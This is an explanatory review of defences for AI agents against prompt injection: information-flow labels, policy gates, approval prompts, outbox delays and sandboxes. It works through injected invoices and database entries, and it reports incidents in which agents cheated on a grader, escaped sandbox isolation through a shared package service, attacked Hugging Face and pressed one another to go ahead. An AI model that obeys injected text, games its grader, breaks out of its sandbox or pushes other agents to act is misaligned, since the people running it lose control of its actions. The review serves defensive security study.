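A company may give separate agents access to its database, email and calendar, with a coordinator to divide the work. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the group. In their example, a user asks the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but an attacker has put an instruction in the applicant database.

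1. The database agent retrieves the records without its planner reading them.
2. The coordinator's quarantined model summarises the records, again without the coordinator's planner reading them.
3. The coordinator puts the summary into a request to the messaging agent.
4. The messaging agent treats the whole request as trusted, because it came from its user. Its planner reads the injected instruction and also emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

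Each agent followed its own plan correctly, but the attacker's text became trusted when it passed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any group of agents with a tool that returns untrusted data can fail in this way if the agents can include earlier results in their requests to each other.

Their extension, multi-CaMeL, separates each request into instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and data, which the planner can use only by name. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels when it is sent. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 3.2 points compared with protecting each agent separately.

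Multi-CaMeL covers only groups in which each agent takes requests from a single parent. It doesn't prevent branch steering, and it inherits the errors that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's tracking of data.

In a group of agents, Trident makes all the planners share one monitor and one pair of budgets. Separate budgets would weaken the bound considerably, since five agents with 20 bits each could together allow 2^100 traces. In a small test with a coordinator and several specialist agents, *Trident* reports that injected text reached the coordinator in 17 of 90 attacked runs without the defence. With the defence, there was one apparent case, but the text turned out to be booking dates from the user's own request.

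## Checking tool calls and asking for approval

A planner can propose a payment to the wrong company even if it never reads the caterer's email, and if it does read the email, it may propose the payment the attacker wants. In both designs, the reference monitor, or gate, decides whether the payment goes ahead.

### One payment through the gate

Faramesh is little more than such a gate, so the steps are easy to see. Suppose the planner proposes to pay the caterer $3,200. Fatmi describes what happens next.

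1. The gate parses the proposal into typed fields, such as the person the agent acts for, the operation, the account and the amount.
2. It puts the fields into a normal form, with a fixed order, standard names and all default values filled in. It then computes a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the action changes.
3. It computes a verdict from the normalised action, the policy and the current state, such as how much the agent has already spent. The verdict is "permit", "deny" or "defer". A deferred action waits, usually for a person.
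4. It records the verdict in a log, together with the fingerprint and the version of the policy. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so a later change to the log would show.
5. If the verdict is "permit", the gate signs a permit for that fingerprint. The payment tool runs the call only if the permit matches it.

A permit to pay $3,200 to one account cannot be used to pay $3,300 or to pay a different account. If the gate crashes, times out or cannot find the policy, it issues no permit and the payment does not happen. In 200 tests with a timeout or an emergency stop, the gate let nothing through.

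When a person approves a deferred payment, the gate adds the approval to the state and repeats the check. An old approval therefore does not allow a payment that a newer policy forbids.

Agents also retry calls that seem to have failed, so an agent could pay the caterer twice. Faramesh runs an action with a given fingerprint only once unless the policy allows repeats. Fatmi sent a million copies of one request from 64 parallel workers, and the action never ran twice. This limit protects against accidents more than attacks, since an attacker can change the amount by a cent to get a new fingerprint.

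Faramesh's median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% of its decisions took no more than 9.61 milliseconds. Fatmi, who developed Faramesh, measured these times on a single Apple M1 workstation that also held the log, so they include no network delay. A gate that served a whole company would probably be slower, but it could be much slower and still add little to an agent's run time. An average Trident run with GPT-4.1 takes 34 seconds, most of which is spent running the models.

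### Who holds the keys

The permit protects the money only if every request to the bank must go through the gate. If the agent holds the bank's access key and can run code, an injection could make it send its own request directly to the bank, bypassing the gate. The injection could also make the agent send the key to the attacker, who could then use it without the agent.

*Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) requires that the credentials for a target system, and network access to it, stay with the gate. Fatmi suggests issuing a credential only after a "permit" verdict and limiting it to the approved action. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, counts storing secrets and issuing credentials as part of the trusted computing base. It also lists access tokens with too many permissions as a typical precondition for attacks through cloud services.

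A gate can miss calls even when nobody has stolen a key. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers its gate as a proxy that users can place between an existing agent and its external tools. This needs no changes to the agent, but the proxy cannot check calls to tools built into the agent, because those calls never pass through it. To cover them, developers must put the check inside the agent's software.

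Facts can also change between the verdict and the payment. He and Yu's gate issues a certificate that lists the conditions an action depends on, and rechecks them just before the action runs. Their policies also specify what evidence an action needs. If any is missing, the gate returns "unknown" and requests it without approving the call. A company's policy could require confirmation of new bank details from a separate source, so a second email from the same sender would not be enough.

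In 390 trials of He and Yu's prototype, 120 actions ran and none caused the kinds of harm the researchers had modelled. A simpler gate that checked the current policy let just as many actions finish, but it accepted evidence that all came from one faulty source. The researchers constructed these trials on a local machine to test particular mechanisms, so the results don't measure how often such faults occur in practice.

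### One call or a sequence of calls

A rule that caps each payment at $5,000 does not stop five payments of $4,000, which total $20,000. A rule that allows only one payment stops the second, but the gate must keep a record of earlier payments to apply it.

*Trident* writes such rules as finite automata, which are diagrams of states connected by arrows. Each arrow names a tool and a condition on the call, and the gate allows a call only if it matches an arrow leading out of the current state. The automaton can also save values for later. In the caterer's case, it first allows the agent to read Jane's email, then saves the sender and allows a reply only to that person.

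Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, present a gate called Conseca that checks each call separately. They acknowledge that this is a weakness, because a flood of emails can be harmful even if each email is harmless on its own. They also expect rules on sequences of calls to be hard to write, because an agent can find many ways to do a task.

The period a rule covers also matters. A limit of one payment per task still lets an attacker collect five payments by planting an invoice in each of five tasks. Preventing this requires a running total across tasks, like the cumulative spending limits that Fatmi's gate can keep in its state.

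### The caterer's email meets three policies

Trident combines three policies. An ordinary call has to pass all of them.

| Policy | Who writes it | What it allows in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Root policy | An administrator, before deployment | Mail within the company and to vendor contacts on file; payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file |
| Task ceiling | The policy model, from the user's request | One payment to a vendor on file; replies to Jane and to one vendor contact |
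| Task policy | The policy model, from the user's request | At first, only reading Jane's email and replying to her |

The root policy is too broad to use alone. It has to cover every office task in the company, so it would let the agent share the attendee list with all the staff. The task ceiling removes most of that freedom, but neither policy can specify the payee, because the payee's name appears only in the email.

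Trident uses templates, which are rules with a blank to fill in. The administrator writes them in advance, and the policy model selects one for the task. The model may make a template stricter but cannot write a new one. The payment template permits one payment of at most $5,000 to an account θ, provided θ comes from a vendor record on file. Here θ is the blank, and the gate fills it in during the task.

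1. The planner learns which of the three vendors sent the invoice, and looks up that vendor in the company's records.
2. The gate copies the account number from the record into the template. No model takes part in this step.
3. The task policy now allows one payment to that account. A second template similarly allows one email to the contact on the same record.
4. A successful payment uses up the permission.

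Both of the attacker's lines now fail. The false account number is untrusted because it comes from the email's text, and the template accepts only a number from a vendor record. The attendee list would go to an address that belongs to neither Jane nor the vendor's contact. Both calls also break the root policy, so the gate blocks them without asking the user. This prevents the user from approving them by mistake.

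The user can approve actions that exceed the task ceiling, but never ones that exceed the root policy. If the caterer also charges a small fee for a broken dish, the user can approve a second payment to the account on file. The user cannot pay a caterer that the company has never used until the administrator adds it. If a caterer does change banks, somebody has to update the vendor record, and a fraudster may well send the next false notice to that person.

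### Who writes the policy

An administrator can write rules without an attacker's influence, but has to write them before knowing the task. Tsai and Bagdasarian tested fixed policies on 20 computer tasks, such as backing up important files by email. With no policy, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks. A strict policy that blocked every change to files or mail reduced this to zero. With a permissive policy that blocked only deletion, the agent completed 12.2 tasks on average, but it could also follow an injected request to forward emails about security flaws.

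Conseca instead has a language model write a new policy for each task. The model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and some context the developer has declared safe, but no email text. Ordinary code then enforces the policy. The agent completed 12.0 tasks, about as many as under the permissive policy. In all but one task, the gate stopped the agent from forwarding the emails. The exception was a request to "perform the tasks in urgent emails".

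That exception resembles the caterer's case. Tsai and Bagdasarian recognise that a model limited to trusted text cannot predict which actions an email will call for, so its policy will be either too loose or too tight. Trident's policy model has the same limitation. Its templates cover the needs an administrator foresaw, and the user decides on the rest.

Deciding what to include in the safe context also needs care. Conseca's prototype trusts file names, but people often save attachments under the names their senders chose, which could contain instructions. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out a similar risk with email addresses, which can also be long enough to hold instructions.

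Progent, the gate by Shi and colleagues, gives its policy model more information. The model writes the first policy from the user's request and can propose a new one after each tool result. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if it allows nothing that P did not:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, to search for a tool call that the new policy P′ allows and the current policy P forbids. If the solver finds none, Progent applies P′ immediately. If it finds one, P′ would expand the agent's permissions and needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink or stay the same.

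The caterer's email shows how an injection could still widen them.

1. The first policy allows the agent to read Jane's email, since that is all the request makes clear.
2. Once the agent has read it, the policy model decides whether an update may be necessary. At this point it has not received the text of the email.
3. It then reads the email and writes a new policy with rules for a payment and some replies. If the false notice fools it, one of those rules allows a payment to the attacker's account.
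4. The solver correctly reports an expansion, but it would do the same for the genuine account. It compares sets of calls and has no information about who wanted them.

The outcome now depends on the approver. Shi and colleagues ran most of their tests with an approver that accepts every expansion, which they present as the worst case. With that approver, the gate will enforce the attacker's rule just like any other. An approver that rejects every expansion blocks the attacker, but it also blocks the legitimate request involving the caterer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also criticises the updates for this reason, and in *Trident*'s tests of Progent, injections did widen the policy.

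Narrowing a policy carries a smaller risk than widening it. Suppose the current policy allows payments to any account, and an attacker's email persuades the model to restrict them to the attacker's account. Progent applies this change without asking for approval. Its guarantee still holds, because the old policy already allowed payments to the attacker, but the gate will now block the genuine payment.

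### Gaps in the rules

Any policy will have gaps, whoever writes it. In *Trident*'s AgentDojo tests, one attack succeeded even when the user was assumed to be perfectly attentive. The injection told the agent to visit a web page, and the hand-written root policy for chat tasks let any task visit web pages without approval.

Rules written by a model can be wrong in less obvious ways. Tsai and Bagdasarian give an example for a user named Alice who wants to answer urgent work emails. The rule checks only that the sender contains the text "alice", so "malice" would pass too. It also requires the word "urgent" in the subject line, which would block a sensible reply to an email headed "Server down". Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler rule language for future versions. Conseca also attaches a plain-language reason to each rule, but this helps a reviewer only if the reason matches what the rule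 does.

To find out how much the hand-written rules contributed, the Trident researchers replaced their root policies with generic ones that allowed all reading and required a task rule or the user's approval for any change. On ReplanInject with GPT-4.1, task completion under attack fell only from 54.2% to 52.5%, while approval requests rose from 0.91 to 1.07 per run. If the user granted every request, attack success rose from 4.1% to 5.8%. On these tasks, careful root policies saved the user little work and mattered more for limiting the harm from a bad approval.

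### Holding effects back

A gate that decides on each tool call immediately may allow three harmless-looking steps before the fourth reveals the problem. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by delaying a task's effects until the gate can examine them together.

In one example, an agent investigates a computer failure. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the summary may carry the key into the message. Cordon handles such a task in three stages.

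1. While the agent works, changes to files go into a private copy of the workspace. Messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results contributed to which later ones.
2. When the work is ready, Cordon checks the file changes, the waiting messages and the links between them against the policy.
3. If they pass, it copies the changes into the real workspace and releases the messages. If they fail, it discards both.

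Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows. Without a defence, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences prevented the harm in 14 and detected it only afterwards in another 5. Cordon prevented it in all 45. The comparison gives Cordon an advantage because the researchers built the workflows around risks that spread over several steps and tested simplified versions of the other defences. The results still show that a check on one step can miss evidence that is clear from the whole task.

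The delay did little to hinder ordinary work. Cordon completed 90.0% of a set of customer service tasks, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected agent, and both completed every task in a sample from Terminal-Bench. When a person approved every risky workflow, the average time rose from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds.

An outbox would help with the five payments of $4,000, because the gate could add them up before any money moved. It is less suited to tasks that depend on a reply, such as asking the caterer a question, because the message must go out before the task is finished. Once Cordon has released an outward action, it can only record the action and help people repair the damage. Its guarantees do not cover tools whose effects it cannot observe.

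### A person as the last check

When a call passes Trident's root policy but no rule for the task covers it, the gate approves the call automatically if all its inputs are trusted. Otherwise, the request goes to the user for approval.

The value of asking for approval depends on the user, so *Trident* measures attack success in two ways. The first assumes a user who approves every request without reading it. The second assumes a user who rejects every request that shows the attacker's call, meaning one that names the attacker's account or another target of the attack. Real users will fall somewhere in between.

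On ReplanInject, attacks succeeded in 3.4% to 4.8% of runs, depending on the model, when the user approved every request. None succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed an attacker's call. *Trident* also estimates that at most 0.6% of attacks would succeed if the user wrongly approved one in ten of those requests.

The same tests counted how often each defence asked. The table gives the number of requests per attacked run, with the range across models.

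| Defence | AgentDojo | ReplanInject |
|---|---|---|
| Trident | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.91 to 1.25 |
| FIDES with approvals | 0.65 to 0.77 | 1.19 to 1.46 |
| Progent | 1.06 to 1.62 | 1.17 to 3.29 |

Shi and colleagues say Progent's approval burden is low because only 6% of policy updates in their AgentDojo tests were expansions. But an agent can propose many updates in one task, so even a small share can lead to more than one approval request per run.

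Only 5.7% to 8.8% of Trident's approval requests on ReplanInject showed the attacker's call. Most of the others were for actions that the task needed, so a user who wants the work done has to approve most requests and still notice the malicious ones. Every one of these runs contained an attack. Attacks would be much rarer in ordinary use, so the habit of approving requests would be stronger.

An attacker might try to wear the user down with many approval requests. In tests, injections written to do this did not increase the number of requests. The strongest adaptive attack tested on Trident with GPT-4.1 raised the success rate to 10.0% for a user who grants every request. It never succeeded without first producing a request that showed the attacker's call.

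### How well people check

Evidence from coding agents suggests that people who approve actions make mistakes far more often than one time in ten. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people stop paying attention to what they approve. Some users avoid the requests with a sandbox, which takes effort to configure, and others switch off all permission checks.

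Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This figure alone does not show that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. A blog post by Hyrax describes a more telling test, in which Anthropic's testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

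If Trident's users missed the attacker's call as often as these testers missed dangerous commands, roughly 3% to 4% of the attacks on ReplanInject would succeed, several times the estimate of 0.6%. The comparison is rough. Asking for approval only about once per task and marking untrusted content on the screen should help Trident's users, and a strange account number may be easier to spot than a harmful line of code. But asking less often is unlikely to be enough, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

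Anthropic replaced most of the requests with a classifier that reviews each command, and made this the default for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August 2026. Hyrax reports that in the same test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as the session went on. Anthropic ran this test on its own product, but the gap is so large that the conclusion probably holds for routine commands. The classifier is still a probabilistic check, and it missed 116 dangerous commands. For a $5,000 payment, a fixed rule about vendor records is better than the classifier or a tired user.

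### Planning to ask less

Agents can also plan their work so that fewer actions need approval. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. Unlike FIDES's planner, which does not know the rules that the gate enforces, Prudentia's planner receives the policy for each tool and the current label of its own conversation. Before it opens a hidden piece of untrusted text, it is supposed to explain why it needs to and list the calls it will make afterwards.

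An agent can often finish its task without reading untrusted text. If it does have to read any, it can ask the user to endorse the text, or skip that request if it will take no consequential action afterwards.

Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals an agent needed in the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential call needed 48.2 approvals on average over the whole set. Labels and policy checks reduced this to 32.4 with no loss of completed tasks, and hiding untrusted text, as FIDES does, reduced it to 18.8. With o4-mini, FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and Prudentia 19.2. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%. The measure ignores failed tasks, so this lowers Prudentia's count a little, but too little to explain a drop of almost half.

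Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals when using o3-mini, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asked for approval. It never needed to ask for approval on WASP, a set of browser tasks such as posting a comment. None of those tasks required reading untrusted text, so they were the easiest case for this approach.

These counts assume that a person answers correctly each time. Asking fewer questions may improve the answers. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they receive but only 3% of individual requests, which hints at this effect, though people may simply have more reasons to reject a plan, such as disliking the approach. Replacing many small questions with one large one also makes a wrong answer more consequential.

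## Isolating the computer the agent works on

A gate can check a payment because the payment tool does only one thing and its arguments give the payee and the amount. Many agents also have a shell, a tool that runs any command a person could type. Dehghantanha describes a coding assistant whose user asks it to find a popular Python project and set it up. The assistant chooses a project, copies the files and runs the installer. If an attacker has put an instruction in the project's description, the assistant may also download the attacker's program and run it.

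Each of these steps can be a call to the same shell tool. One permitted command can do what many named tools do, and a gate cannot reliably predict a command's effects from its text. An office agent that runs code, even just to add up the caterer's invoice, has the same power.

Developers usually respond with a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach while it runs. The sandbox acts only when the program tries to open a file or a connection, so it doesn't need to interpret the command. Dehghantanha treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" and counts the sandbox as part of the trusted computing base.

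### The parts of a sandbox

A sandbox usually combines several controls, each with its own assumptions.

| Control | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Gives a program its own view of files and other programs | The kernel, which all containers on the computer share, has no flaw the agent can use |
| Virtual machine | Gives the agent a simulated computer with its own kernel | The software that simulates the computer has no such flaw |
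| File limits | Let the agent read or change only certain folders | Those folders hold no secrets, and nobody later runs their contents with wider permissions |
| Outgoing network limits | Allow connections only to listed destinations | No listed destination can pass data on to an attacker |
| Short-lived credentials | Give access to one service for a few minutes | The agent cannot renew them or exchange them for stronger ones |
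| Separation between agents | Gives each agent its own computer, storage and identity | The agents share no service to which they can all write |

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to files, memory and the network. A flaw in it can let a program in one container take over all the others. An agent that takes over the kernel of a virtual machine still has to get past the software that simulates the machine, which usually exposes much less code to attack than a kernel does.

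Limits on file access can also protect other checks. An injection could make GitHub Copilot's agent switch off its own approval prompts by changing its settings. Making those settings read-only would have prevented this.

The assumption about network destinations is easy to get wrong. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) quotes the network rules for ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The rules let agents contact the public sites that supply Ubuntu and Python packages and download some tools for building software, and block everything else. Agents only need to download from these sites, but anyone can publish a Python package, so an agent with an account could upload data to the Python site for a stranger to collect.

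A similar incident happened at OpenAI in May 2026. Agents in a training run could reach the web only through a centrally controlled service. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found access credentials that people had accidentally published for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. They used the credentials to set up a relay there and made a web search through it. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this incident to the more serious one in July.

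### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model, which was responsible for most of what followed. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber tasks. The agents also ran without the system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products.

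The agents were trying to pass the test, and many looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. No outsider was attacking them or giving them instructions. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most agents had already obtained the answer by cheating. They continued because they wrongly believed the grader also checked how they had found it.

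The agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internally hosted package service that could fetch packages from the internet. The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to send their own requests, and so reached the internet without a direct connection.

On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine that hosted its container and tried to contact the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection, but the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, which it could still access and which had an internet connection. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with no direct connection had no access to the internet.

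Artifactory also undermined the separation between agents, without their having to exploit a flaw. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for installing packages, which also let them write files to Artifactory. Since May, agents had been leaving each other notes there. An investigation by the research institute METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

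The agents went to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold solutions to their tasks. They got in using 14 published credentials that still worked and flaws they discovered in the site's software. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Other agents became administrators of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 secrets stored there, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

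OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. They let the test continue. When the agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and stopped giving new runs the shared credential. But agents could still reach the rebuilt service, and it could still reach the internet. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

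### An ordinary isolation failure

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called the incident the first real loss of control over AI. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), the security engineer Horatau calls it a "classic security isolation/segregation failure". OpenAI had put a service with internet access inside the same boundary as the agents, and the service could not distinguish between agents because many of them used one credential.

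Horatau compares this with web browsers, whose developers assume that hostile code will eventually escape the sandbox and so also limit what it can do afterwards. In Horatau's view, OpenAI did not design for that possibility, even though it was testing models trained to find security flaws. The company also left material from the earlier break-in where any agent could read it, and on 19 July another model used it to make itself an administrator.

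Horatau is right about the design. The notes in Artifactory required no special ability, and on 19 July agents took over one of OpenAI's computers through a Linux flaw that was already public. But the article's title goes too far, because the agents also found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and at Hugging Face and combined them into an attack that would once have needed a skilled team. Horatau expects most medium-sized companies to recognise the same weaknesses in their own systems, which is more worrying if software can now find and combine them.

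Security experts interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) suggested testing the most capable models on computers with no outside connection. This would remove the route through a shared service. It suits tests for which staff can install all the software beforehand, but not an agent whose job is to answer email.

### What OpenAI changed

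OpenAI first moved all the affected research workloads into virtual machines, blocked their outgoing traffic and removed Artifactory. Its August report describes a longer-term design that allows for the possibility that an agent has already taken over a program, a service or a whole computer. The main changes to isolation are:

- High-risk runs may not reach the internet directly or through another service. If they need web content, they can use only a tightly controlled cache.
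- Two separate network controls apply to these runs, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. An agent that takes over its virtual machine still faces the second.
- Agents and the services they use cannot change their own network rules.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any supporting service that agents can still reach.

The first and last of these changes correct the mistake that the July repairs left in place, because they cover indirect routes as well as direct connections. OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack the research environment regularly, since a later change to the system could open a new route.

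Monitors now read agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff called to a severe alert should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the staff who investigated the June alert would probably have had to stop the test, because the activity they found was real.

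OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company used the incident to improve its monitors, so this estimate may be too favourable. Monitoring of this kind also depends on agents writing down what they intend to do. These agents did so openly, even when they planned to deceive the grader, but some future models may not.

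The safeguards that OpenAI left out would probably have helped a great deal. In preliminary experiments, the production system prompt and surrounding software made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The automatic reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. Developers have to turn some of these safeguards off to measure how dangerous a model can be, so such tests need a stronger sandbox than ordinary use does.

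An office agent can use some of the same ideas. The caterer's agent could run its code in a virtual machine with no network connection, and send mail and payments only through the gate, which would hold the credentials outside the machine. But like Artifactory, the gate would then be a service that the agent can reach and that can connect to the outside. It therefore needs to accept only a few kinds of request and be small enough to test thoroughly, unlike a general-purpose package service.

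### Planners that search for gaps

Most boundary designs assume that the planner is honest but that hostile text may deceive it. Dehghantanha's survey lists five kinds of adversary, none of which is the planner: outside attackers, people who supply malicious content, attackers in the software supply chain, insiders and compromised services. In the Hugging Face incident, though, the task came from OpenAI, and the agents came up with the idea of breaking out.

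Many of the defences against injection would not have reacted. FIDES gives a trusted label to a harmful call that the planner generates before it reads any untrusted text. If the administrator's root policy allowed such a call, Trident would approve it without asking the user. Against a planner that searches for gaps in the defences, that root policy matters more than the checks on where data came from.

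Such a planner can also learn from its failures. It receives every error message and can immediately try something else, whereas someone who hides an instruction in an email has to write it in advance and usually learns little about what went wrong. OpenAI found that the longer its agents reasoned, the more likely they were to take part in the message board and the Hugging Face attacks.

Guarantees that hold for every possible planner, such as Bhattarai and Vu's theorem about gates, are still useful, but a planner that searches for gaps may find a case where the theorem's assumptions are false. The 1972 Air Force panel designed for this situation because it expected hostile users to write programs that looked for ways around the monitor.

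An agent that searches for gaps can also write an indirect prompt injection that manipulates another agent. One OpenAI agent reasoned that it should not harm Hugging Face's systems without permission, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from each other, which meant that one agent could manipulate another. Separating agents prevents them from manipulating each other this way and from sharing discoveries.

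The behaviour also appears outside hacking tests. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that linked to files it could not open, and it tried to break into Artifactory to reach them. Another agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the page had no setting for this. It discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time. Training rewarded this kind of success, and such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. An office agent that cannot open the caterer's invoice might look for a way around the block for the same reason.

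Other companies' incidents give weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and the company later found a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The usual cyber safeguards were off. The models did not have to break out of an isolated environment, and they may have mistaken the real systems for part of the simulation. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

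The UK AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The only limit on those actions was the model's understanding of its task, which is no substitute for a network control. In a case closer to OpenAI's, an external tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

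### Tests in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic also measures how often its models leave a sandbox that it has deliberately made easier to escape. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

The test measures how readily a model uses an existing gap. The large drop since Mythos 5 suggests that training can change this tendency, but the difference between the two newer models is too small to mean much. The test does not measure how well a properly built sandbox would hold, which depends more on a model's ability to find flaws, and that ability has been growing. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

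Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in Anthropic's separate behavioural audits, awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes the models' behaviour, or in which direction. Opus 5.5 had almost the same sandbox rate as Mythos 5.2 with less of this awareness, which is a weak reason to think that awareness does not explain most of the improvement. Still, Mythos 5.2's rate in a real system with the same gap may be higher than 3.1%.

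Even at a rate of 3.1%, a company that runs agents 100 times independently has about a 96% chance that at least one run will use a gap. Most real sandboxes should have fewer gaps than one that Anthropic weakened on purpose, so this is not a forecast for ordinary use. But where agents can exchange messages, as they did through Artifactory, one agent that finds a gap can tell all the others.

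## Harm that breaks no rule

Even if the labels are correct, the sandbox has no gaps, and every call goes through the monitor, the caterer's email can still do harm, because a policy that lets the agent finish the job also lets it do the job badly. An attacker can change a value that the policy accepts, influence a choice between permitted actions, mislead the user without causing any tool call, or add a request to a text that the user told the agent to obey.

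### A false amount

Suppose the caterer's real bill is $3,200 but the email asks for $4,900. In Trident, the planner puts a sealed handle for the amount into a payment to the caterer's account on file. The monitor records the amount as untrusted, but the payment rule accepts any amount up to $5,000. The payment goes through without a request for approval, and the company loses $1,700.

This is a deliberate choice because, as *Trident* explains, no trusted record states the amount.

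The extra money goes to the caterer, so an outsider profits only with a second trick, such as asking the caterer to refund the overpayment to a different account. A dishonest caterer would profit directly, but this is ordinary overbilling, which companies already dealt with before they had agents.

### The wrong vendor

The planner also uses the data model to identify which of three vendors on file sent the invoice. In *Trident*'s example, the vendors are Panera, Starbucks and Dunkin Donuts, and Panera sent it. If a line in the email makes the data model pick Starbucks, the money goes to Starbucks. The payment passes every check because the account number comes from a trusted record. The task's rules allow only one payment, so paying Panera afterwards would need the user's approval.

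This is branch steering, and the influence budget does not prevent it, because the false answer uses no more of it than the true one. The worst outcome here is a payment to another approved vendor, which the company can probably recover. The attack is more serious when a permitted branch deletes files or cancels an order.

### A false report

Now suppose the attacker adds the line "We received your card payment on Friday, so nothing is due." The data model reports that there is no invoice to pay. The agent pays nothing and tells the user and Jane that everything is settled, although the caterer is still owed the money. The only outward action is the message to Jane, which the user asked for. *Trident* acknowledges that its design does not prevent misleading summaries.

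Some attacks work entirely through the model's answer. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025) describes instructions hidden in uploaded documents. One tells the model to reply only that the document has format problems, and another tells it to call the document outdated and mostly useless. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing injections, includes attacks that make the model advertise a product, send the user to a phishing site or falsely report an unpaid bill. None of these attacks needs a tool, so a monitor on tool calls won't detect them.

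A false report can also undermine human review. A user who doubts the new bank details should ring the caterer, but the phone number in the summary might have come from the attacker.

### "Do what this email says"

The original request named the event, the sender and the account to pay from. Suppose the user instead writes only "do what Jane's email says", and an injected line instructs the agent to share the attendee list with all staff so that everyone can check their entry. The root policy in *Trident*'s example permits this, but no rule for the task does, so the monitor prompts the user for approval. The user may approve because they have just told the agent to do whatever the email says.

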